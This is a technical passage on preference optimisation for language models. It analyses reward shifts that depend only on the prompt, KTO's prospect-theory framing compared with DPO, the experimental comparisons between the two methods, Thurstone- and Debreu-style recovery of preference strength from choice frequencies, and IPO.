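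For example, suppose half of all prompts are about stains and half are about medicines. Policy A earns an average reward of 2 on stains and 1 on medicines, while policy B earns 1 and 5. The overall average is 1.5 for A and 3 for B. If we add 100 to every reward for a stain prompt and subtract 7 from every reward for a medicine prompt, both overall averages rise by 46.5. B is still ahead by 1.5, even though users with stains now look far better served than users with questions about medicines.

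Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that utilities have the same freedom as rewards. They consider a developer with preferences over whole policies and assume four standard axioms: the developer can compare any two policies, the comparisons are transitive, small changes in probability don't cause jumps in preference, and a preference for π1 over π2 survives mixing each of them with the same third policy (independence). Under these axioms, there is a reward function whose expected value ranks policies exactly as the developer does. The proof uses a theorem from economics about bets whose payoffs may be worth more in some circumstances than in others, and treats prompts as the circumstances.

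Their Theorem A.2 establishes how unique this function is. Two reward functions r and r′ rank all policies identically by expected reward if and only if

r′(x,y) = a·r(x,y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The "if" direction is the constant-shift calculation again, with scaling added. For the "only if" direction, suppose the two rankings agree. Expected reward under r′ must then be an increasing function F of expected reward under r. If a weighted coin decides which of two policies answers, the expected reward of this mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' expected rewards, under either reward function. F must therefore turn weighted averages into weighted averages, which an increasing function can do only if it is a straight line with a positive slope a. So r′ − a·r has the same expected value under every policy. Since changing the answer to a single prompt can't change that value, r′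 − a·r must be the same for every answer to that prompt, and hence depends only on the prompt.

This theorem greatly weakens the objection that equivalence classes hide utility. If utility is any function whose expected value ranks policies in the order a person prefers, then b(x) is as arbitrary in utility as f(x) is in reward. Preferences over policies don't determine b(x), so DPO loses no information about the person by leaving f(x) undetermined. DPO's class is even narrower than the theorem requires, since Bradley-Terry choices also fix the scale a. To maintain the objection, a critic has to reject one of the premises, for example by arguing that the value people experience is a non-linear function of reward, as prospect theory implies.

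Another premise is that policies don't influence which prompts arrive. In a conversation they do, because a user's second message depends on the first answer. Suppose two first answers are equally good, but one tends to lead to follow-up questions with f(x) = 5 and the other to questions with f(x) = 0. A developer who adds up the rewards from each turn will train the model to steer users towards the first kind of question, though no annotator expressed a preference for it. Treating the whole conversation as one long response removes the problem, because the arbitrary term f then depends only on the opening prompt.

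The factor a in Theorem A.2 must be the same for every prompt, and the critics have a better case on this point. In the stain and medicine example, multiplying only the medicine rewards by 0.1 leaves the best answer to each prompt unchanged but reduces B's advantage on medicines from 4 to 0.4. A's advantage on stains is still 1, so A is now the better policy.

Whitfill and Slocum use a case like this to prove that no algorithm given only which response won can always find the best available policy. Two developers could agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about how much medicines matter relative to stains. They would produce identical datasets, so any algorithm would give them both the same policy, which would be wrong for one of them. Bradley-Terry avoids this in theory because the stakes can be inferred from how often each response is chosen, provided that choice sharpness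 κ doesn't vary between prompts.

Some training methods deliberately discard prompt-specific scale. *VeriGate* (2026) trains models with scores for the individual steps of a response. For each prompt, it subtracts the average score from each step's score and divides by the standard deviation, so replacing the scores with a(x) times the scores plus b(x) has no effect on training. This normalisation is a sensible defence against a scoring model that drifts over time, but it also gives the gap between a good and a dangerous answer about medicines no more weight than a gap between two good answers about stains.

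Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can still affect the path of training. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that such a shift leaves DPO's updates unchanged but not PPO's. Two PPO runs with equivalent rewards could therefore produce different policies if they stop before reaching the optimum.

### Uses for which the level matters

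Developers also use reward functions for purposes other than ranking policies, and several of these depend on f(x).

Suppose an assistant declines to answer when its best available response scores below zero. The three answers about the jumper score 0, 1 and 2 under the original reward function. *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions that earlier RLHF work normalised rewards to average zero on each prompt, which would make the scores −1, 0 and 1 if the three answers count equally. DPO's own normalisation makes them −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. The dry cleaner therefore scores 1, 0 and −0.31 under the three reward functions, and falls below the threshold only under the last, although all three functions are equivalent.

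With DPO's implied reward, this assistant would never decline. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so training can't make every response less probable. At least one response therefore always has an implied reward of zero or more, however bad the available answers are. A developer can avoid this by including a refusal among the responses that annotators compare. Whether an answer beats a refusal depends on the difference between their rewards for the same prompt, which doesn't change when every reward for that prompt shifts by the same amount.

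Developers often generate many responses, score them with a reward model and keep the best for further training. If they keep the best response to each prompt, f(x) doesn't affect which responses they choose. But if they pool the responses to all prompts and keep the top tenth, they will keep more responses to prompts with a high f(x), even if those responses are mediocre.

*Poolwise* (2026) examines this kind of selection and compares average scores across groups of prompts for seventeen publicly released reward models. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the average differed by 0.32 standard deviations between single-turn prompts grouped by length. Part of that difference may be real, since models may answer some kinds of prompt better than others, but comparing responses to the same prompt can't show how much. Training a reward model to predict numerical ratings does set the overall level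 of scores for each prompt, but only as reliably as raters apply the same standard across prompts.

**Taking the minimum of several rewards.** To stop a policy from exploiting the errors of a single reward model, some developers train several and use the lowest score, hoping that at least one model will score the exploitative response low. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the minimum and the median are meaningless if each model has its own prompt-dependent offset f(x).

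Suppose one reward model gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 3. If we rank each response by the lower of its two scores, B wins by 1 to 0. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but A now wins by 2 to 1. With only one reward model, such a shift could never change the best response to a prompt. The average of the two models favours B by 1 point in both cases.

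*Helping or Herding?* addresses this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero. This gives the models' rewards a common baseline, but the baseline is a convention and doesn't show which prompts really have good answers.

Shifts can also distort estimates of uncertainty. When collecting preference data, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several reward predictors. Two predictors can give the same gap between every pair of responses but scores that are 50 points apart, which looks like high uncertainty when there is none. The method therefore includes a similar term to keep the scores centred on zero.

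A developer might want to know whether a model serves people with tax questions as well as people with cooking questions. If the average reward is 1 on tax and 3 on cooking, a difference in f(x) could account for the whole gap. Similarly, a model's average reward can rise from one month to the next just because users ask more about cooking. Comparing two models on the same month's prompts avoids this problem. Developers can also compare how much each topic gained from training, as long as annotators choose equally reliably on both.

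## The KTO argument that likelihood does not fix human value

A prompt-specific shift cannot change the ranking of policies by expected reward, but that answers the objection to DPO only if people value responses in proportion to their reward. Under prospect theory they don't, and a shift can turn a loss into a gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues base their objection on this. Their theorem is correct if the reference point stays fixed, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they first drew. KTO's good experimental results probably have other causes.

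### How prospect theory values an outcome

In its general form, prospect theory's value function converts an outcome z into a subjective value:

v(z) = (z − z0)^α if z ≥ z0,

v(z) = −λ(z0 − z)^α if z < z0.

Here z0 is the reference point. For most people the exponent α is below 1, so the tenth dollar won adds less value than the first, and the tenth dollar lost hurts less. This makes people cautious when they stand to gain and willing to gamble when they stand to lose. The factor λ gives losses extra weight.

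*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Its expected value is $60, but most people would give it up for much less. With the median values of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, the gamble's subjective value is 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 = 20.1, the same as that of about $30 for certain.

KTO leaves out the part of the theory that replaces probabilities with weights to account for how people tend to overweight extreme outcomes. If the gamble had a 60% chance of paying $50 and a 20% chance of paying $100, someone might treat those chances as 50% and 30%.

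### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of *human-aware losses*, or HALOs. Let r̂(x,y) be the implied reward. A loss belongs to the family if it is an average, with a plus or minus sign for each example, of terms of the form

v( r̂(x,y) − average of r̂(x,y′) over y′ from Q ),

plus a constant that depends only on the data. Q is a distribution over responses to the same prompt, and it supplies the reference point. The function v can be any function that never decreases.

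DPO belongs to this family. Its Q puts all the probability on the rejected response and its v is log σ, so the value of the chosen response is log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)). This is the log-likelihood of the annotator's choice. If people valued responses this way, maximising preference likelihood would maximise human value by definition.

Ethayarajh and colleagues object that log σ(z) doesn't match how people value losses. For large losses, log σ(z) is close to z, so each further unit of loss reduces value by about as much as the one before, whereas in prospect theory it reduces value by less.

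PPO-Clip, the usual form of PPO, is also a HALO. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that these methods outperform plain imitation of good answers partly because they are HALOs. But the definition accepts any non-decreasing v, so being a HALO is only weak evidence that a loss matches human psychology.

### The KTO loss

Write ℓ(x,y) for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so that the implied reward is βℓ. KTO's loss for a single labelled response is

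λ_D × [1 − σ(β(ℓ(x,y) − z0))] if it is desirable,

λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z0 − ℓ(x,y)))] if it is undesirable.

KTO replaces prospect theory's power function with the logistic function σ. Both curves flatten as gains or losses grow, but σ stays between 0 and 1. KTO has no separate KL penalty. Its β multiplies the log-ratio, as in DPO, and also sets how steeply value changes near the reference point. A larger β means more risk aversion over gains and more risk seeking over losses.

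The reference point z0 is KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average of ℓ over responses sampled from the current policy. A desirable response therefore counts as a gain only if training has raised its log-probability by more than this average. Suppose β = 0.1, z0 = 2, ℓ = 12 and λ_D = λ_U = 1. A desirable response then has a value of σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and a loss of 0.27, while an undesirable one has a loss of 0.73. Before training, ℓ and z0 are both zero, so every response has a loss of 0.5.

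KTO includes z0 to discourage crude changes to the policy. If the policy makes desirable responses more probable in a way that also increases its divergence from the reference policy, z0 rises and the loss doesn't improve.

Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z0 by pairing each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt, averaging ℓ over these pairs and replacing a negative average with zero. They use the same estimate for every example in the batch and treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. The estimate is biased, but they argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, because people overweight responses they have judged recently.

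Loss aversion would enter KTO through the weights λ_D and λ_U. Both equal 1 by default, so KTO has no loss aversion unless they are changed. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more.

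KTO and DPO also learn most from different examples. The size of KTO's update is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = β(ℓ − z0). This factor is 0.25 when u = 0 but only 0.045 when u is 3 or −3. KTO therefore learns little from a desirable response to which the policy currently gives a very low probability. DPO, by contrast, makes its largest updates on the pairs it fits worst.

Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because an example that looks badly wrong may be mislabelled. It can also be a weakness, since some hard examples are correctly labelled and the policy needs to learn from them.

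### Theorem 4.2 and its proof

By Theorem 4.2, if the value function is logistic, then for a reward function r_a there is another, r_b(x,y) = r_a(x,y) + h(x), that gives the same optimal policy under the KL penalty and the same Bradley-Terry choice probabilities, but a different distribution of human values.

To prove it, let h(x) = c, where c is the same positive number for every prompt. Since r_b and r_a differ only by a prompt-specific shift, Rafailov and his co-authors' two lemmas give them the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. Now hold z0 fixed. The value of each response changes from

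σ(β(r_a(x,y) − z0)) to σ(β(r_a(x,y) + c − z0)).

Because β is positive and σ is strictly increasing, every value rises. The average value under any policy rises too, so the distribution of values must have changed.

Ethayarajh and colleagues instead use Taylor series and conclude, too strongly, that any two different reward functions in a class have different value distributions. Suppose one prompt has responses with rewards of 0 and 1, another has responses with rewards of 5 and 6, and all four are equally common. Adding 5 to the first pair and subtracting 5 from the second swaps the two sets of rewards, so the overall distribution of values doesn't change. The theorem still holds because it needs only one suitable shift, and adding the same constant to every reward is enough.

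The jumper example shows the effect. The table uses β = 1 and a fixed reference point of z0 = 1.

| | Bleach | Dry cleaner | Cold water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal probability, with or without a shift | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Value with the original rewards | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Value after adding 3 to every reward | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Value after subtracting 3 from every reward | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

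In all three cases, 88% of annotators choose cold water over bleach. The average value under the optimal policy is 0.63 with the original rewards. It rises to 0.97 after adding 3, which makes even the answer that ruins the jumper count as a gain, and falls to 0.09 after subtracting 3, which makes even the best answer count as a loss.

### When the reference point moves

The proof fails if the reference point depends on the rewards. Suppose people compare an answer with the average answer they get to the same question. Under the optimal policy the average reward is 1.58, so the three answers have values of 0.17, 0.36 and 0.60. Adding 3 to every reward raises the average to 4.58 and leaves the three values exactly as they were. In general,

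r(x,y) + h(x) − average of [r(x,y′) + h(x)] = r(x,y) − average of r(x,y′),

because h(x) is the same for every response to the prompt.

The HALO definition and KTO's formula for z0 both use a reference point of this kind, an average over responses to the same prompt. The KL divergence is the average of ℓ, and for an optimal policy βℓ equals the reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing z0 separately for each prompt therefore gives the same KTO values for every reward function in the equivalence class. The theorem avoids this by treating z0 as a fixed number.

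*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, averages the divergence over all prompts in the dataset. If z0 were the average reward over all prompts, a constant shift would still cancel, but a shift that varied between prompts would not. Suppose half the prompts are about stains and half are about tax. Adding 3 to the rewards for stains and subtracting 3 from those for tax leaves the overall average unchanged, but raises the value of every answer about stains and lowers the value of every answer about tax. With this kind of reference point, the theorem requires a shift that varies between prompts.

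KTO also doesn't learn the level of reward from people. It works with implied rewards, whose level is only a convention, as in DPO. Even if the true level matters to users, computing σ(β(ℓ − z0)) doesn't reveal it.

Whether people have a fixed reference point when they read a chatbot's answer is an empirical question. They might compare the answer with what they could have found through a search engine, a standard that doesn't depend on the chatbot's other answers. But they might get used to good answers and expect more. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave open which reference points suit language. They also write that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

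### Different values and better policies

If the reference point is fixed, Theorem 4.2 shows that one policy can have different values under two reward functions that fit the choices equally well. The theorem doesn't compare that policy with any other, so it can't show that DPO selects the wrong policy.

In the jumper example, cold water has the highest value in every row of the table because σ is strictly increasing. A developer who could choose any policy would always recommend cold water, without needing to know the shift.

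The shift can matter when the policy has to compromise. Suppose policy A always recommends the dry cleaner, while policy B recommends cold water half the time and bleach half the time. Both have an expected reward of 1 and, with the original rewards, an average value of 0.50. Adding 3 to every reward makes A slightly better, at 0.95 against 0.93. Subtracting 3 instead makes B slightly better, at 0.07 against 0.05. People are cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses, so someone choosing between A and B would have to know whether the outcomes are gains or losses.

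A KL penalty forces a compromise of this sort. If a developer maximises the average *value* minus the KL penalty, with β = 1, the optimal probability of cold water is 0.41 under the original rewards and 0.35 after adding 3. This gives critics of DPO a stronger argument than Theorem 4.2, because the optimal policy now depends on something that pairwise choices don't identify. But the argument requires a fixed reference point and a different objective from the one DPO was designed for. It also counts against KTO when KTO trains on the same choices, since they don't determine which policy is right.

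### A narrower conclusion in the later version

The 19 November 2024 version of the KTO paper concludes from the theorem that "maximizing preference likelihood does not mean one is maximizing human utility". A revised text, in circulation by September 2026, explicitly assumes a fixed reference point and concludes only that preference likelihood doesn't identify prospect-theoretic values. In a note, Ethayarajh and colleagues say that they revised some of the proofs and wording, but that the theoretical claims are unchanged from the version published at ICML 2024.

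The note is reasonable if "theoretical claims" means the formal statement of the theorem, which asserted only that a second reward function exists. However, the conclusion has changed from a failure to maximise utility to a failure to identify values. The revised conclusion means that the data leave several possibilities open, which follows from the theorem once the reference point is fixed. The earlier conclusion also needs an argument that some other policy would serve people better.

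*SLIME* (2026) proposes another method for training on preferences. It still draws the stronger contrast, describing DPO as optimising the likelihood of relative preferences and KTO as maximising the human utility of individual responses.

### What approval labels add

Most of the original KTO experiments started from ordinary preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every chosen response desirable and every rejected response undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. Splitting the pairs this way can't add information, because the labels are determined by the choices. Two reward functions that predict the same choices also predict the same labels, so any advantage KTO has on such data must come from something other than recovering the shift. Splitting can even lose information, since it discards the record of which response beat which.

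Genuine labels can provide information that pairwise choices do not. Suppose people read one response at a time and approve of it with probability σ(r(x,y) − t(x)), where t(x) is the standard they apply to that prompt. If they approve of bleach, the dry cleaner and cold water 27%, 50% and 73% of the time, the three answers lie 1 point below the standard, exactly at it and 1 point above it. If the rates are 88%, 95% and 98%, the answers lie 2, 3 and 4 points above it. Pairwise choices would be the same in both cases. When the standard is also the reference point of prospect theory, approval rates therefore show where each answer lies relative to that reference point.

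They still don't separate the quality of the answers from the standard people judge them by. A low approval rate for tax answers could mean that the answers are poor or that people expect more from them. This may not matter for prospect-theoretic value, which depends only on the distance from the reference point.

KTO's loss also makes limited use of approval rates. Suppose a share q of people approve of a response, and λ_D = λ_U = 1. The expected loss is

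q(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − q)σ(u) = q + (1 − 2q)σ(u).

Whenever q is above one half, the loss keeps falling as u rises. Approval rates of 51% and 99% therefore both push u up without limit, although the push is much weaker at 51%. An ordinary logarithmic loss would instead be lowest where σ(u) = q, so u would still reflect the approval rate. In practice, a policy can't raise every popular response indefinitely, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1.

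Real approval labels do have practical advantages: they are cheaper to collect than comparisons, and they can mark both answers in a pair as bad. Suppose both recorded answers to the wool question would ruin the jumper. DPO trains the policy to prefer the less harmful one, and may make it more probable. If both answers are labelled undesirable, KTO makes both less probable, which leaves more probability for answers that nobody has judged. Those could be better or worse, but at least the policy is not trained to favour an answer known to be bad.

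### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia and Llama models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the target answers in the supervised fine-tuning data. When fine-tuning came first, the two methods performed about equally well. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Without fine-tuning, models trained with DPO tended to give long, rambling answers and invent further turns of the conversation, while those trained with KTO gave answers of about the same length as before.

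KTO's largest gain over DPO came on mathematics. Both methods trained Zephyr, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass through UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 39.0 before preference training, 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, DPO scored 44.1 and KTO 52.6. Differences on general knowledge and coding were under one point. KTO did worse on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, at 31.2 against 36.5.

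To test whether KTO needed both responses in each pair, the researchers kept just one response per prompt. KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K with half the data. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model did better with KTO than with DPO even after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and increased the weight on the rest. These results are good evidence that KTO can learn from unpaired labels, but not that it recovers the level of reward, because the labels still came from preference data.

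The ablations, which change one part of the loss at a time, suggest where the gains came from.

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with z0 = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ as the value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with λ_D = 0.5 and λ_U = 1 | 47.0 | 30.5 |

Replacing KTO's logistic value function with DPO's log σ removed 11.0 points of its 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K and all of its lead on BIG-Bench Hard. The two functions differ most on badly fitting examples, which get almost no weight in KTO but heavy weight in DPO. This supports Ethayarajh and colleagues' other explanation for KTO's success, that it handles noisy and contradictory labels better. Removing the reference point lowered scores less, and KTO without it still beat DPO on both tests.

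The last row is hard to square with a psychological reading of the results. Setting λ_D to half of λ_U makes losses weigh twice as much as gains, close to the median ratio of 2.25 in studies of gambling, but it lowered the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard by 22 points. Accuracy on a reasoning test isn't human utility, so neither this drop nor KTO's higher scores on such tests show whether prospect theory describes how people value answers.

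The human evaluation addresses the original question more directly. The team trained Mistral 7B with each method on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. They sampled 256 prompts and skipped those that needed specialist knowledge, leaving 214 comparisons for each method. Paid annotators chose between the model's answer and the dataset's answer. KTO won 72.9% of its comparisons and DPO won 62.1%, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

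Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that Theorem 4.2 helps to explain why KTO's lead was larger with human judges, but the evidence for this is thin. The lead was 10.8 points with people and 5.2 with GPT-4. The published error margins imply that the two leads differ by only about one standard error if the samples are independent, so chance could easily explain the difference. The human judges also made pairwise choices, which a prompt-specific shift can't affect. Their choices are good evidence that people preferred KTO's answers, but they can't show that KTO captured a kind of value that pairwise choices miss.

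### Later comparisons

Later experiments mostly find small differences between KTO and DPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on preference pairs that the models had generated for GSM8K's training problems. All the methods used the same code, data and learning rate. With five runs of each method at 1.5 billion parameters, KTO averaged 50.5% on GSM8K and DPO 49.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 83.9% and KTO 80.2%. Li also tested 18 other variants of DPO, and none did significantly better than the original.

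This comparison may understate KTO. Li used a learning rate of 0.000001 for both methods, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at five times that and report that its best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. However, they also used DPO's learning rate for KTO in their own main experiments, and KTO still came out well ahead on GSM8K. Differences in the data may matter more. UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request and its labels are noisy, whereas Li's pairs all concern mathematics problems with a definite answer. If KTO's main strength is ignoring bad labels, it should have less of an advantage when there are fewer of them. Li didn't test this and used no human preferences.

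Code can be given absolute labels, because a program either passes its tests or fails. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applied DPO and KTO to the same pool of candidate programs. DPO learned from pairs of one passing and one failing program, while KTO could also use unpaired programs. On the seven reported scores, which run from 0 to 1, the methods differed by at most 0.012, and KTO was ahead on five. The results may be close because each pair already identifies one acceptable and one unacceptable program. Only problems where every candidate passes or every candidate fails would give KTO labels that DPO can't use, and those labels may have added little.

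Shunyu Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, compared variants of DPO and found that none was best in every setting. KTO was competitive on reasoning and science questions when training started from base models, which had not yet been taught to follow instructions. DPO did well on instruction following and general knowledge when training started from instruction-tuned models.

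*Humanline* restored the probability weights that KTO had left out, in search of a larger effect. Sijia Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on KTO, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, KTO and GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO. Training on responses the model generated as it learned gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset. Liu and colleagues then modified each loss by limiting how far token probabilities could move and updating the reference model frequently. With these changes, training on the fixed dataset matched training on new responses for all three methods.

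Sijia Liu and colleagues interpret the limits on token probabilities as a model of how people misjudge probability, but most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. The changes also helped GRPO on mathematics, where human perception doesn't affect whether an answer is correct, so the changes may work mainly by improving the optimisation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory, which psychologists developed from choices about money, may not extend to generated text.

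## Recovering strength of preference from choice frequencies

Under Bradley-Terry, pairwise choices show how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, even though each record contains only a winner and a loser. People don't always choose the same answer, and how often they choose it indicates how strongly they prefer it. If they choose cold water over the dry cleaner 73% of the time and over bleach 88% of the time, the gap in fitted reward between cold water and bleach is the larger of the two.

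This inference assumes that people choose more reliably only because the gap in utility is larger. They may also do so because the question is easier to judge.

### How inconsistency measures strength

If a person picks response 1 with probability p = σ(κ(u1 − u2)), where u is utility and κ is choice sharpness, then

log[p/(1 − p)] = κ(u1 − u2).

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which we can estimate from many observed choices. The log-odds are about 1 for a 73% share and 2 for an 88% share, so the utility gap is about twice as large in the second case. This holds for any κ that is the same for both pairs.

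Annotators who never err reveal only the order, because every share is then 100%, however large the gap.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which knowing the order of the outcomes is not enough to choose the best action. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with even chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The agent should gamble if the prize is worth 11, because the gamble then averages 0.5, but not if the prize is worth 9, because the average is then −0.5. An annotator who compares the outcomes without error prefers the prize to safety and safety to the loss in both cases, so these choices cannot show whether the agent should gamble, however many are collected. If the annotator made occasional errors, their frequency would show whether the prize is further above zero than the loss is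 below it.

### Thurstone and Debreu

The idea of measuring strength by inconsistency is about a century old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set it out in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He supposed that a specimen of handwriting, say, makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions vary around an average S with a standard deviation s, and people prefer whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The law is

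S1 − S2 = x √(s1² + s2² − 2ρ s1 s2).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two impressions, and x is the z-score for the share of judgements in favour of specimen 1, so a share of 84% gives x ≈ 1. In the simplest case, Thurstone's Case V, all the spreads are equal and the square root is the same for every pair, so it can serve as the unit of measurement. The Bradley-Terry model is almost the same, but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

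Thurstone knew that the spreads might differ. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he considers three specimens, A, B and C, whose spreads grow by half at each step. B is better than A by A's standard deviation, and C is better than B by B's. People then prefer B to A as often as they prefer C to B, 71% of the time, although the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B.

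The spreads are hard to measure because, as *A Mental Unit of Measurement* notes, every recorded judgement mixes at least two of them. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* nevertheless gives a way to estimate them and a criterion for deciding whether to treat them as equal. Estimation is easier with many comparisons among the same objects. If the impressions are uncorrelated, five objects give ten choice shares but only eight unknowns, since the origin and unit of the scale can be chosen arbitrarily.

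Gérard Debreu showed in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that strength of preference can be recovered without assuming an exact shape for the curve. Suppose people choose a over b at least as often as they choose c over d. If frequency rises with the utility gap, then u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Rearranging gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), so people should also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. Debreu proved that if choices always pass this test, and the options are varied enough to produce every intermediate frequency, then there is a utility function whose differences have the same order as the frequencies, and it is unique except for its origin and unit.

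Most economists of Patrick Suppes's time held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe how Suppes, a philosopher, also opposed this ordinalist view by deriving cardinal utility from choices under uncertainty and from random choice.

Preference datasets for language models don't allow Debreu's test between prompts, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt.

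### When some prompts are harder to judge

Suppose choice sharpness depends on the prompt, and write it κ(x). The noise on that prompt is 1/κ(x). Even with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry then recovers

r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) = κ(x) [u(x,y1) − u(x,y2)],

which is the utility gap divided by the noise.

For example, one answer about a medicine might be better than another by 10 units, but annotators without medical training find them hard to tell apart, so the noise is 10. They pick the better answer 73% of the time. On a spelling question, one answer is better by only 1 unit, but the noise is 0.5 and annotators pick it 88% of the time. The fitted gaps are 1 for medicine and 2 for spelling, although the true spelling gap is a tenth of the medical one. Fitting can also exaggerate the larger gap, if annotators read more carefully when a mistake would obviously be serious.

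More comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't separate noise from utility gaps, because multiplying the noise and all the utility gaps on that prompt by the same number leaves every choice share unchanged. Comparing answers to different prompts would help in principle. If people judged both medical answers against both spelling answers, with the same noise in all four comparisons, the difference between the two medical answers' log-odds against the same spelling answer would give the medical gap. The difference between the two spelling answers' log-odds against the same medical answer would give the spelling gap in the same unit.

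### When the wrong scale changes the policy

If a model could give the best answer to every prompt without trade-offs, the noise wouldn't matter, because dividing the gaps on a prompt by a positive number never changes which answer is best. But it does change how strongly training should favour better answers on that prompt, which matters whenever favouring them involves a trade-off.

With a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap affects the optimal policy. Suppose each prompt has two answers, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β = 1. The optimal probability of the better answer is then σ(gap). Under the fitted rewards, this probability is 73% for the medical question and 88% for the spelling question. Under the true utilities, it would be more than 99.99% for the medical question and 73% for the spelling question. The trained model gives the worse medical answer more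 than a quarter of the time because annotators found the question difficult.

A developer might instead fix a total budget for KL divergence and adjust β to use it up. The table compares two policies that each have an average divergence of 0.22 from the reference policy. The two prompts are equally common, and the worse answer to each is worth 0.

| Policy optimised for | Better medical answer | Better spelling answer | Average utility |
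|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rewards (β = 1) | 73% | 88% | 4.1 |
| True utilities (β ≈ 3.9) | 93% | 56% | 4.9 |

Limited capacity has a similar effect. Suppose a small network can't tell the two kinds of question apart and has to be either cautious on both or brief on both. Caution is better by 10 on medicine, and brevity by 1 on spelling. Caution is therefore the better policy, but the fitted rewards favour brevity by 2 to 1. DPO would favour it too, since annotators choose the cautious answer in only about 43% of all comparisons.

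Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a real DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the examples the loss ended higher than it started. They take this as evidence that DPO sacrifices some prompts for others without any information about which ones matter. Some of the increases may have other causes, such as mislabelled pairs or a failure to generalise to new prompts.

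### Near-certain choices and IPO

Log-odds also cause problems when annotators agree almost completely, because small changes in the choice share then imply large changes in the reward gap. Raising the share from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. A share of 100% requires an infinite gap.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty stops working when every recorded comparison favours the same response, because the fitted reward gap is then infinite. The optimal odds between two responses are the reference odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), so an infinite gap gives the losing response a probability of zero, even with a β of 1,000. A small dataset can show unanimous agreement where people actually disagree. If 80% of people prefer a response but the dataset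 contains only one comparison, the recorded share is either 0% or 100%. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards well short of infinity. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their remedy begins with a more general objective. It maximises

average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

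where the new policy writes y, the policy μ that produced the training data writes y′, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) simply uses the probability itself, Ψ(p) = p. It therefore maximises the policy's *win rate* against μ, minus the KL penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the win rate against the reference policy instead, which comes to the same thing if the reference policy wrote the training responses.

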